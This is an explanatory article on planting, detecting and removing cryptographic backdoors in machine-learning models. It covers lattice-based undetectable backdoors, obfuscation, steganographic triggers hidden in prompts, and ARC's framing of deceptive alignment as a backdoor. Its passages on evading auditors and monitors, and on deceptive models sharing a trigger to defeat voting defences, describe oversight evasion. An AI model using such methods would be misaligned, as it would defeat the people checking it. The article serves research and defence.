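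Third, the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, explain why both conditions matter. If inputs could be fractions, anyone could solve a set of linear equations to find a change that cancels exactly. For the weights (0.83, 1.21, −0.46, −0.07), one such change is (1.21, −0.83, 0, 0). Rounding it to (1, −1, 0, 0) leaves −0.38 instead of zero. But multiplying the original change by 100 gives (121, −83, 0, 0), which has only whole numbers and still cancels, so the inputs need a size limit too. Real weights have many more decimal places, so an attacker would need far larger multiples.

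Digital images and text already meet this third condition, so it is much less restrictive than the other two.

### How well hidden, and how strong?

The main theorem gives two bounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the statistical distance between clean and backdoored models is at most about

√(m/n),

and the backdoor's strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion).

The statistical distance is the largest advantage that any auditor could have in the guessing game, whatever their computing power.

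Suppose the network has a million inputs and 10,000 first-layer units, so n/m is 100. The distance is then about √0.01, or 0.1. If the later layers cause no distortion, the strength is about 2^100 / 100,000, or 10^25. Any pair that an efficient outsider could find would have outputs at least 10^25 times as far apart as Snoogle's.

A distance of 0.1 is small, but it would let an auditor win up to 55% of the games. More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and better hidden, but halving the distance requires n/m to be four times as large. Even with a single first-layer unit, the distance would be around 1/√n, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

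An efficient auditor can obtain much of this advantage simply by squaring all the first-layer weights and adding them up. Snoogle's correction removes almost all of each unit's variation in the direction of the key, so the sum tends to be slightly smaller than an honest layer's. In the example, an honest layer's sum averages 10 billion, with a standard deviation of about 141,000, and Snoogle's average is only 10,000 lower. An auditor who calls a layer backdoored when its sum is below the midpoint between the two averages has an advantage of about 2.8 percentage points.

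This backdoor therefore fails the stricter definition that Goldwasser and colleagues used. As with their ReLU backdoor, an auditor could detect it by examining many models from the same firm. Over 1,800 models, each with its own key, the average sum would be about three standard deviations too low.

Distortion can also reduce the guaranteed strength. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative totals by 0.01 can multiply the distortion by 100 at every layer, so thirteen layers would reduce the guaranteed strength in the example to below one. Snoogle can compensate by compressing more, using 1,000 first-layer units instead of 10,000. The guaranteed strength after thirteen layers would then still be above 10^270, and the distance would fall to about 0.03.

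### Why finding a colliding pair does not prove tampering

An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible key and would certainly find Snoogle's. Finding it wouldn't expose the backdoor, because an honest network contains suitable keys too.

The example has 2^1,000,000 possible keys. Suppose Snoogle's targets lie in a band so narrow that a random key has one chance in 2^99 of putting a given unit's total inside it. The chance that it does so for all 10,000 units is then one in 2^990,000. An honest layer therefore has an average of 2^10,000 suitable keys. Snoogle's layer has a similar number, and nothing distinguishes the key Snoogle chose from the others.

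The auditor could instead count the suitable keys. Snoogle's procedure is more likely to produce layers with more of them, so a high count is weak evidence of tampering. It is the best evidence available, because the ratio of a layer's probability under Snoogle's procedure to its probability under an honest draw is proportional to this count. But the count varies so little between honest layers that it gives the auditor an advantage of at most about 0.1.

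An unlimited auditor could also use the keys they found to make colliding pairs as good as Snoogle's. So the backdoor is hidden even from people with unlimited computing power, but it gives Snoogle an advantage only over people who cannot do the search.

### Why efficient attackers cannot find one

The search is a known problem in statistics, the symmetric binary perceptron, which involves choosing a sign for each input so that all the totals are small. When n/m is 100, some choice of signs shrinks every total to about one part in 2^100 of its usual size. The best efficient algorithms shrink the totals only to about a tenth of their usual size.

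Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that no efficient algorithm can do much better if finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices is hard. Their proof turns an algorithm that chooses signs well into one that finds short lattice vectors. The lattice algorithm scatters random points widely across a lattice and records where each one falls within its lattice cell. If the scatter is wide enough, these positions look random whatever the lattice, so they can serve as the columns of weights in a random first layer. The sign-choosing algorithm then finds signs that make the positions almost cancel. Adding up the original points with the same signs gives a result very close to a lattice point, and with enough points, that lattice point is a vector short enough to solve the lattice problem.

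The same argument applies to the whole network. The later layers cannot create a collision, so an outsider who found a colliding pair could subtract one input from the other and get a change that the first layer almost cancels. The lattices here are unstructured, so the quantum attack that CIRG assessed does not apply.

### A demonstration on pictures of clothes

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network to check that their constraints still allow useful learning. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories, each 28 × 28 pixels. A frozen first layer reduced the 784 pixels to 256 totals, and the later layers used a leaky ReLU. A penalty during training made those later layers nearly preserve distances.

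A linear classifier applied to the network's embeddings reached about 89% accuracy on the test images. Purely linear models reach at most about 84%, so the trained layers had learned something useful.

The researchers added a scaled-up version of the key to make the altered pictures visibly different. This could push black or white pixels outside the permitted range, so they first made all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer together than those of two different ankle boots. With some settings, the distance between colliding pictures was orders of magnitude smaller than the distance between other pictures in the same category.

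The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but the network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. With n = 784 and m = 256, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a guaranteed strength of about 0.02, even before distortion. An auditor who added up the squared weights would gain an advantage of about 16 percentage points. Bogdanov and colleagues left a precise estimate of the distance for future work.

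### Searching for competing collisions

A separate experiment tested how well outsiders could do against a single backdoored layer with 100 inputs. The researchers tried three methods that look for a change of −1, 0 or +1 to each input:

- The single-input method changes only the input whose weights are smallest overall.
- The running-total method goes through the inputs in turn and chooses each change to keep the totals small.
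- The rounding method finds a fractional change that cancels exactly, then replaces each entry with its sign.

The running-total and rounding methods each had 100 attempts, and the table gives their best results. Smaller numbers mean better cancellation.

| First-layer units | Planted key | Single input | Running total | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
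| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The running-total method did best each time, but its results were still about 190 million to 390 million times as large as the planted key's. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly a billion.

The researchers also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. If a key cancels too precisely, it stands out from all the alternatives and LLL can recover it. In tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the cancellation was not too precise, and the researchers expect rounding errors to make it fail in larger layers. These results are weaker evidence than the lattice proof, because an attacker can reduce rounding errors by running LLL with more decimal places. The tests also did not include BKZ, a stronger lattice algorithm.

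The planted keys in this experiment were too strong to be statistically hidden. In an honest layer with 100 inputs and 30 units, the best keys shrink the totals only about tenfold, whereas the planted key shrinks them more than a billionfold. An auditor with unlimited computing power who found such a key would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient auditors may still be unable to detect the tampering, but they have not proved it. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the weights of a backdoored layer of this size, though it checked only whether they followed a bell curve.

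### What the key cannot do

Adding the key to an input leaves the model's output the same when it ought to change, but doesn't let Snoogle choose that output. If the model rejects a loan application, it also rejects the application with the key added. Snoogle therefore cannot use this backdoor to get a rejected loan approved, or to make a language model write insecure code when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The altered input is also not a trigger in the usual sense, because it doesn't switch the model to a different behaviour. It is an open question whether a trainer could gain other or stronger kinds of control while staying hidden from auditors with unlimited computing power.

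As with the CLWE backdoor, a single altered input and its original are enough to reveal the key.

An honest developer could use the same construction to prove that it trained a model. It would reveal z, and anyone could check with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an all-zero input. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a z from the weights. But anyone who saw z could then present it as their own, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a checker that the developer knows z without disclosing it.

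## Can a defender catch the trigger when it arrives?

A defender who watches a model in use only has to decide whether each input is a trigger, and does not have to find the trigger in advance.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender with unlimited computing power nearly always catches the trigger if the backdoor changes few enough of the model's answers. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every model.

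### A game between attacker and defender

In the earlier constructions, Snoogle altered an application to suit its classifier. Here Snoogle has to accept the application as it is and alter the classifier instead. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, such as loan applications, and an original classifier f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A referee draws one input x\* at random from that distribution. This is the trigger.
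3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored classifier f\*. It must give the wrong answer on x\*, meaning a different answer from f, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gives the defender f and a fresh random input. If it lands tails, she gives the defender f\* and x\*. The defender has to say which.

In symbols, the third move requires

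Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The attacker must choose both classifiers from an agreed class, such as all networks of a certain size. The defender can read the classifier they receive and see its outputs on as many random inputs as they like. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

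### Why the referee draws the trigger

Suppose there are a million possible applicants, and every classifier in the class approves exactly one of them. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick two applicants at random, Alice and Bob, and use Alice's application as the trigger. The original classifier would approve only Alice, and the backdoored one would approve only Bob.

If the coin lands heads, the defender sees a classifier that approves Alice and a random application that the classifier refuses. If it lands tails, the defender sees a classifier that approves Bob and an application from Alice that the classifier refuses. Either way, the defender has a classifier that approves one random person and an application from a different random person. Apart from a one-in-a-million coincidence, the two cases look the same, so the defender can only guess how the coin landed.

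If the trigger is random, however, the defender can catch it. Suppose the original classifier approves only Alice and the referee draws Carol. The original refuses Carol, so the backdoored classifier has to approve her. The defender can therefore call any approved application a trigger. This rule gives a false alarm only when a random applicant happens to be Alice.

The order of the moves matters for the same reason. If the attacker saw Carol's application before choosing the original classifier, they could choose one that approved Carol and a "backdoored" one that approved somebody else. The attacker would then be removing a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender could again only guess.

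Real defenders can sometimes tell from the answer itself that something is wrong. A command to delete a user's files is suspicious whichever model produced it. But an approved loan looks the same whether or not the applicant deserved it, and a subtle flaw in a program may look like an honest mistake. The game covers these harder cases, because a defender who sees only a 0 or a 1 can't tell whether it is the wrong answer.

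### Learning a fresh copy and taking a vote

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some classifier in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class in which each classifier approves exactly one applicant has VC dimension 1. For any single applicant, some classifier approves them and another refuses them, but no classifier approves two applicants.

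Christiano and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is d, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof supplies the constants. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attacker can hold any method to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these figures are above one half.

For example, a classifier that multiplies 999 numbers by weights, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off belongs to a class of VC dimension d = 1,000. If the backdoor may change one answer in a million, dε is 0.001. The best defence then wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of games.

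The defence predicts what the original classifier would have answered:

1. Collect the suspect classifier's answers on 200,000 random applications.
2. Learn a fresh classifier from those answers alone, and ask it about the application under suspicion.
3. Repeat this with new random applications, say 2,000 times.
4. Raise the alarm if more than half of the fresh classifiers disagree with the suspect one.

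A batch of 200,000 applications has at most a 20% chance of containing any whose answer the attacker changed, so at least 80% of the batches should be the same as if they had come from the original classifier. With a million applications per batch, that chance could be 63%, and the attacker might win the vote. Smaller batches make each fresh classifier less accurate, but its error rate here is still only about 0.5%. The proof bounds false alarms at 1% and missed triggers at about 2%, which gives the figure of 98.5%.

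The attacker's best reply is to make some inputs unpredictable. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and puts the remaining probability on the last. About 0.1% of the time, the trigger is one of the 999 rare inputs. The defender then can't infer the right answer for that input from the answers on the others, and has to guess.

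The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, notes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the same 98.5% guarantee requires the backdoor to change at most one answer in a trillion.

To recover the original answer without relearning, the defender can pick a single random classifier from the whole class, strongly favoring those that rarely disagree with the suspect one. A typical nearby classifier will not share the attacker's answer on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues proved that this method's guarantee is weaker than relearning's by only a logarithmic factor. They consider it more promising in practice because it needs one draw instead of many rounds of training, and the defender might approximate it by adding noise to the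 network's weights.

The general learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that has an efficient learning algorithm. Such an algorithm can reach any desired accuracy, with high probability, from a reasonable number of random examples. One exists for weighted sums with a cut-off, but not for circuits in general if one-way functions exist.

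### How obfuscation defeats an efficient defender

Ideally, program obfuscation would scramble a program so well that someone with the scrambled code could learn nothing more than they could by running it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) gives the core of the argument, which is that someone with a program's code can use it in ways that someone who can only run the program cannot, such as giving the program its own code as input.

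Cryptographers settled for a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suppose two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1. If somebody obfuscates one, no efficient reader can tell which.

The attack also needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks random. It can be built as a tree from a pseudorandom generator that stretches one seed into two. The key is the seed at the root, and each input bit selects the left or right seed at the next level. For the input 101, the program goes right, left and right, then outputs one bit of the seed it reaches.

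A puncturable pseudorandom function allows the key's owner to let someone else compute every answer except one. To puncture the tree at 101, the owner hands over the seeds for the branches 0, 11 and 100 instead of the root seed. These seeds are enough to compute the answers for the other seven inputs, but the answer for 101 still looks random. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key needs only 128 seeds.

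The attacker in the game uses these tools as follows:

- The original classifier f is an obfuscated program that computes the function with the full key.
- After seeing the trigger, the attacker punctures the key there. The backdoored classifier f\* is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key, plus a stored answer for the trigger that is the opposite of the right one.

We can see why the defender fails by comparing both programs with a third, which has the punctured key and the correct stored answer. The third program gives the same output as the full-key program on every input, so an efficient defender can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, which is correct in one and wrong in the other. To tell those two apart, the defender would need to know the function's true value at the trigger, which looks random to anyone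 with only the punctured key. An efficient defender therefore wins barely more than half the games.

With 128-bit inputs, this backdoor changes the classifier's answer on one of the 2^128 possible inputs. If a billion bits are enough to describe any classifier in the class, the class has VC dimension at most a billion. By the statistical theorem, a defender with unlimited computing power would then fail less than once in 10^28 games. The defender therefore has enough information to catch the trigger, but no efficient defender can use it.

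The theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient iO exist, and it rules out only a defence that works for all polynomial-size circuits. The original classifier in the proof gives answers that look random, so it would be useless for deciding on loans. An efficient defence might still work for the functions developers actually train. Christiano and colleagues left open whether one exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length.

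### A defence that is cheaper than learning

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender can catch a trigger by counting the tests.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be right 99% of the time. The defender raises the alarm if an input reaches a leaf of the suspect tree only after 17 or more questions. A random input has at most a 1 in 2^17 chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so false alarms occur less than 1% of the time.

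A trigger has to reach a deep leaf because the backdoor can change so few answers. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 10 in the original tree and depth 12 in the backdoored tree, the results of at most 22 questions determine both leaves. At least one in 2^22 inputs, or about one in four million, therefore reaches the same two leaves and gets a changed answer. For these figures, under the theorem, the backdoor can change fewer than one answer in ten billion, so the two depths must add up to at least 34. The depth in the original tree is almost always 16 or less, so the depth in the backdoored tree has to be at least 18.

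This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and the defender doesn't need to know how the tree behaves on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reached its answer. They would like mechanistic defences for richer models, but a simple version already fails for logical formulas.

A defender can't always catch the trigger by watching for a part of the formula that does something unusual. Suppose a formula takes a 100-bit application and approves it if the last two bits are both 1. A backdoored version also approves if the first 99 bits are all 1. The simplest way to write this version includes a part that outputs 1 for the trigger but for only one in 2^99 random inputs, and a monitor could watch for that. But Thomas Read found an equivalent way to write the formula in which, on random inputs, every gate receives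 every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no single gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives. A defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a more revealing form.

### Backdoors in obfuscated neural networks

In the game, the attacker builds a new classifier for each trigger, but Snoogle wants a single classifier that it can deliver to the bank and use with any applicant. Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to build one that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, provided that honest firms also obfuscate their networks.

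The honest procedure is to train a network by any method, convert it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. The conversion rounds each input to a fixed number of bits, which reduces accuracy only slightly. If the output changes at most 100 times as fast as the input, rounding to 20 bits shifts the output by at most about 0.0001. Snoogle follows the same procedure but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

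Goldwasser and colleagues had found iO too weak for this, because a backdoored classifier and a clean one sometimes give different outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues avoided the problem by using a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits.

Snoogle picks a secret seed and stores the generator's 256-bit output for that seed in the circuit. The least important bits of each application have room for a seed and a signature. The circuit runs the generator on the seed it finds there, compares the result with the stored string, and checks that the signature is valid for the rest of the application. If both checks pass, the circuit gives the answer Snoogle wants.

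To see why an auditor cannot detect this, suppose Snoogle stored 256 coin tosses instead of the generator's output. No efficient auditor would notice the change. The tosses have at most one chance in 2^128 of matching any of the generator's possible outputs, so almost certainly no application could pass the check. The circuit would then give the same answers as the clean one, and iO would hide the difference.

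This proof would not work with a fixed hard puzzle such as RSA-2048. Every backdoored network would have the same solution, and an auditor might have that solution built in. The definition of undetectability covers every efficient auditor, including that one, so Snoogle needs to be able to generate a new random puzzle for each network.

Anyone who sees one of Snoogle's altered applications learns the seed but still cannot sign a new application. However, every altered application contains the same seed, so a bank that caught two could compare them, find the 128 bits they share and block any later application with those bits in the same place. Snoogle could respond by storing many strings and using each seed only once.

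### Hiding a trigger in ordinary text

Text has no unimportant last bits to overwrite, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography to hide the seed in a language model's prompt. They assume a function that can hide a secret string in an innocent-looking message and later extract it. Their backdoored system contains an honest model and a malicious one, and it switches to the malicious one when the hidden string passes the check. After obfuscation, no efficient auditor can tell this system from an obfuscated honest model.

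In a simple illustration, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, which any reader would notice. In practice, an attacker would need a subtler encoding, such as a choice between synonyms.

This version leaves out the signature because it is unclear which part of a prompt an attacker should sign and which part should hold the signature. Without a signature, anyone who extracted the seed from one prompt could hide it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues left non-replicable triggers for language models to future work.

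Kalavasis and colleagues also point out simple defences. A second language model could erase the code by correcting the spelling of every prompt, and a bank could invalidate the signature by adding a little noise to each application. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier proposed a related defence that averages a model's answers over random changes to the input, though it works only for sufficiently smooth models. Kalavasis and colleagues expect attackers to find ways around such fixes.

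### Obfuscation is still far from practical

Nobody could run these constructions on a real network today. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) traces iO from the first candidate for all circuits, by Garg and colleagues, to a version by Jain, Lin and Sahai that rests on well-founded assumptions. In one early line of work, obfuscating a formula of size s produced a program of size about s^10.92. Later work reduced this to s^5, which is still 10^15 for a formula of size 1,000.

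The running times are just as bad. According to Buterin, the schemes with the best security proofs take more than λ^10 steps, where λ measures how hard they are to break. For a typical λ of 100, that is more than 10^20 steps. A newer scheme, Diamond iO, is far faster but relies on less tested assumptions. In July, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) still judged it infeasible to run.

An attacker might use a less rigorous method instead. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Its security does not follow from the hardness of any well-studied problem. As with a hash function, people would trust it only after it had survived years of attacks, and earlier attempts at similar goals have a poor record. Local mixing could hide a backdoor from today's inspectors without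 the theorem's guarantee.

A more basic limitation is that the backdoored network is only hard to tell apart from honest networks that are also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that firms have good reasons to obfuscate, since it could protect their designs and private training data while letting customers run the model themselves. But hardly any firm could do this now, so an obfuscated network would stand out, and a bank could avoid this attack by refusing to accept one.

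### Deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment. ARC sets out the correspondence:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | Model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored classifier | Model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere |
| Distribution of inputs | Training data |
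| Trigger | Input that shows the model it is no longer in training |
| Attacker | The training process |

Nobody plants a backdoor in this case. Treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption, and ARC acknowledges that an attacker without restrictions always wins, but that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

Under the statistical theorem, detection is possible when deceptive behaviour is rare compared with one over the VC dimension. ARC expects any deceptive behaviour that survives training to be this rare, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often enough on its training data.

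The constants make this result less reassuring. Suppose a network with a billion parameters trains on ten billion examples, and bad behaviour survives training if it would appear about once among them. Then dε is 0.1, and the proven guarantee of 1 − 15dε is no better than guessing. With a hundred billion examples, the guarantee rises to 85%.

A more serious problem is that a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about what would distinguish deployment from training, so it isn't random. The voting defence works because a random trigger is unlikely to affect the fresh copies, but a trigger the model has worked out might affect them too. The fresh copies could also become deceptive for the same reason the first model did. ARC concludes that the defence probably relies on the flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models.

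Choosing a more "normal" model near the suspect one has a similar weakness. It assumes that deception is unusual, but many researchers worry that training might favour deception because planning towards a goal is a general and powerful strategy.

ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences. A deceptive model needs some internal process that detects when it has left training, and this process should be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs. A monitor that could recognise the process would work whether or not the trigger was random. Such a defence is possible for decision trees, but researchers have few other examples.

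The obfuscation theorem, however, suggests that a defender might fail to catch the trigger in a trained network, since trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a punctured key inside an obfuscated program, though it might produce something with a similar effect. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. In the theorem's construction, a defender with the full key could compute the right answer for the suspect input and compare it with the model's. ARC hopes that a record of training could serve the same purpose as the full key.

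It therefore suggests new versions of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, or the attacker has limited computing power. In another version, the attacker could choose the trigger, but it would have to meet a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

### Watching for the factors of RSA-2048

The factoring trigger is hard to produce but easy to verify, which helps the defender once the model is in use. A monitor can divide RSA-2048 by each long number in a prompt. If the remainder is zero and the number is neither 1 nor RSA-2048 itself, the number is a factor, and the monitor can block the prompt before the model replies.

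Once somebody published the factors, a monitor could search for their digits. Dividing is safer because it also catches factors that someone has found and kept secret. In late November 2026, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that somebody had cracked RSA-2048, though Paganini (2026) reported in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* that no public evidence supported it.

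Outside defenders might learn of a real breakthrough late. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned through classified channels of a new threat to encryption now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

The monitor also has to recognize numbers in every form the model can. A user could write the factors in hexadecimal, spell them out in words or spread the digits over several messages. A monitor that checked only ordinary decimal numbers would miss factors that a capable model might still recognize.

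All of this assumes that the defender knows which number to divide. They could find RSA-2048 in the weights or guess that a backdoor might use such a famous number. If Snoogle had used its own secret primes and obfuscated the check, the defender would have no number to divide. Blocking every prompt that contains a long, random-looking number would also block many legitimate prompts, since programmers routinely paste keys and hashes into their questions.

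The voting defence does not require such knowledge. Suppose developers train several fresh copies on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. None of those prompts contains Snoogle's primes, so the copies cannot learn the check. When a prompt does contain the primes, the suspect model's answer differs from the copies' normal answers, which alerts the defender. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because Snoogle chose the trigger, but the reasoning behind the defence still applies.

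The monitor would be expensive, since the developers would have to train the copies and run all of them on every prompt. Language models also word their answers differently each time, so the monitor would have to compare what the answers do instead of their exact text.

If the model had become deceptive through ordinary training, the copies might do so too. The vote would show disagreement if each copy responded to a different signal. But the factoring of RSA-2048 would be widely reported and easy to confirm, so several deceptive models could independently come to use it as their signal. They would then all misbehave on the same prompt, and the vote would show no disagreement.

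## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor may still be able to remove one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands. Soap removes germs that people can't see, and does no harm if there are none. The bank could likewise treat every classifier it buys without first looking for a backdoor.

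The undetectability theorems do not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it, because they do not cover what happens to a backdoor when somebody processes the model's inputs and answers. But some methods fail, such as further training, which can leave a signature check intact.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Suppose an applicant submits a form that Snoogle has signed. The alterations invalidate the signature on almost every copy, so the classifier gives its usual answer on those copies and the bank reaches the decision it would have reached without Snoogle's signature.

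Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give the standard guarantee. The defender adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the input. If the winning answer appears on a fraction p of the noisy copies, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a fraction p of the bell curve lies below. If 97.7% of the copies agree, R is 2σ. If only 60% agree, R is about 0.25σ, which gives little protection.

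Goldwasser and colleagues proved a version in 2022 for models that an attacker may have designed. After smoothing, two inputs much closer together than σ always get nearly the same output. The smoothed model is also about as accurate as the original, with added error that grows with σ. The accuracy guarantee requires the true answers and the distribution of inputs to be smooth, but the bank can check the accuracy on its own records. Smoothing needs a constant number of queries per input.

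The weak point is the choice of σ. It has to be much larger than Snoogle's changes, whose size the bank may not know, but too much noise makes the classifier useless. If Snoogle knows σ, it can make larger changes or protect its signature with an error-correcting code.

For example, suppose the noise flips the last bit of each colour value in a scanned payslip with probability 10%, and Snoogle signs only the higher bits. A 512-bit signature and the bit that holds the decision would both survive in fewer than one in 10^23 copies. But if Snoogle writes each of these 513 bits 15 times and the check takes a majority vote for each bit, they all survive in about 98% of copies. This uses about 5% of the scan's 150,528 colour values, and still changes each by at most one brightness step.

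An attacker can also corrupt a model's answers for every input near a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a firm with a secret list of favoured people. If the detector also clears every return that closely resembles a favoured person's, smoothing averages only wrong answers, so the backdoor survives. These returns are so rare that the detector's measured accuracy barely changes.

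### Rebuilding an answer from random queries

A defender can avoid a corrupted neighbourhood by querying the model on random inputs instead. This works if a known rule links the correct answers to one another. A problem is called randomly self-reducible if solving random instances is enough to solve any particular one.

Suppose the true function f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The defender picks a random r, queries the suspect model M twice, and computes

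M(x + r) − M(r).

Suppose f(x) = 3x, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The model computes f correctly except at 7, where it outputs 90 instead of 21. With r = 50, the defender queries the model at 57 and 50, receives 70 and 49, and subtracts to get 21. The defender has recovered the right answer without querying the model at 7 or knowing that the model is wrong there.

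The method fails only if one of the two queried inputs is corrupted. Here that happens when r is 0 or 7, which is 2 of the 101 possible values. In general, r and x + r are each uniformly random, so if the model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, one attempt fails with probability at most 2ε. This bound holds even though the two queries are not independent.

The defender then repeats the attempt k times with fresh values of r and takes the most common answer. If ε is below 1/4, the probability of a wrong result is at most

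exp(−2k(1/2 − 2ε)²).

This bound is loose when ε is small. In the example, the exact chance that at least 8 of 15 attempts fail is less than one in a billion.

Knowing the method doesn't help Snoogle, because it can't predict r. To make most attempts fail, it would have to corrupt at least a quarter of all inputs, and the bank would notice that in an ordinary accuracy test. The method needs the same number of queries even if x is a list of a thousand numbers, whereas learning a linear rule of that size from scratch takes about a thousand examples.

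### Real numbers make errors grow

Incomes and house sizes do not wrap around as remainders do, so if x is an unusual input, x + r may fall outside the range the model covers or in a region Snoogle has corrupted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore pick two random points on a straight line through x. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the whole range of inputs, so the model is probably right at both. The true function is linear along that line, so its values at the two points determine its value at x.

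The algorithm chooses the second point's distance r from x with probability density proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the number of dimensions. A uniform choice along the line would pick points close to x too often. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. A uniform choice along a radius would land in the inner half of it 50% of the time, while a random point in the ball has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of landing there.

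The two points therefore tend to be far from x and at similar distances from it, which magnifies errors. If the distances are 0.99 and 0.97, and each value is off by at most £1, the calculated value at x can be off by up to (0.99 + 0.97)/(0.99 − 0.97) = £98. The algorithm discards pairs whose distances are too close together and takes the median of the results from the remaining pairs.

Suppose that on at least 99% of inputs, both the model and some linear rule are within η of the true value. The theorem then guarantees that, except with negligible probability, the corrected answer is within 20nη of the linear rule's answer on every input. If a model values houses from 100 measurements (n = 100) and is normally accurate to within £1 (η = £1), the corrected valuation is guaranteed to be within £2,000 of the linear rule's. Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within that margin.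 If the noise in the true values is not malicious, a refined method that also uses some trusted examples removes this bias and makes errors grow more slowly than n.

The same idea works when the true function is a polynomial of degree d. The defender queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. But errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, leaving out a constant, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 730 million, so the model would have to be almost exact.

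These methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region (one with no holes or dents), an assumption that real loan applications don't satisfy.

### Cleaning a whole model

Local mitigation corrects one answer at a time, while global mitigation produces a complete clean model. In both cases, the result must be accurate and nearly the same whatever the attacker did. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make a security assumption about the data, but they require only that the suspect model be accurate, which the defender can test.

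Their global method applies to functions of bits, written as +1 and −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For example, suppose a loan rule looks at three of an application's 100 bits and takes a majority vote. It equals

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is too small. Here they all have size ½.

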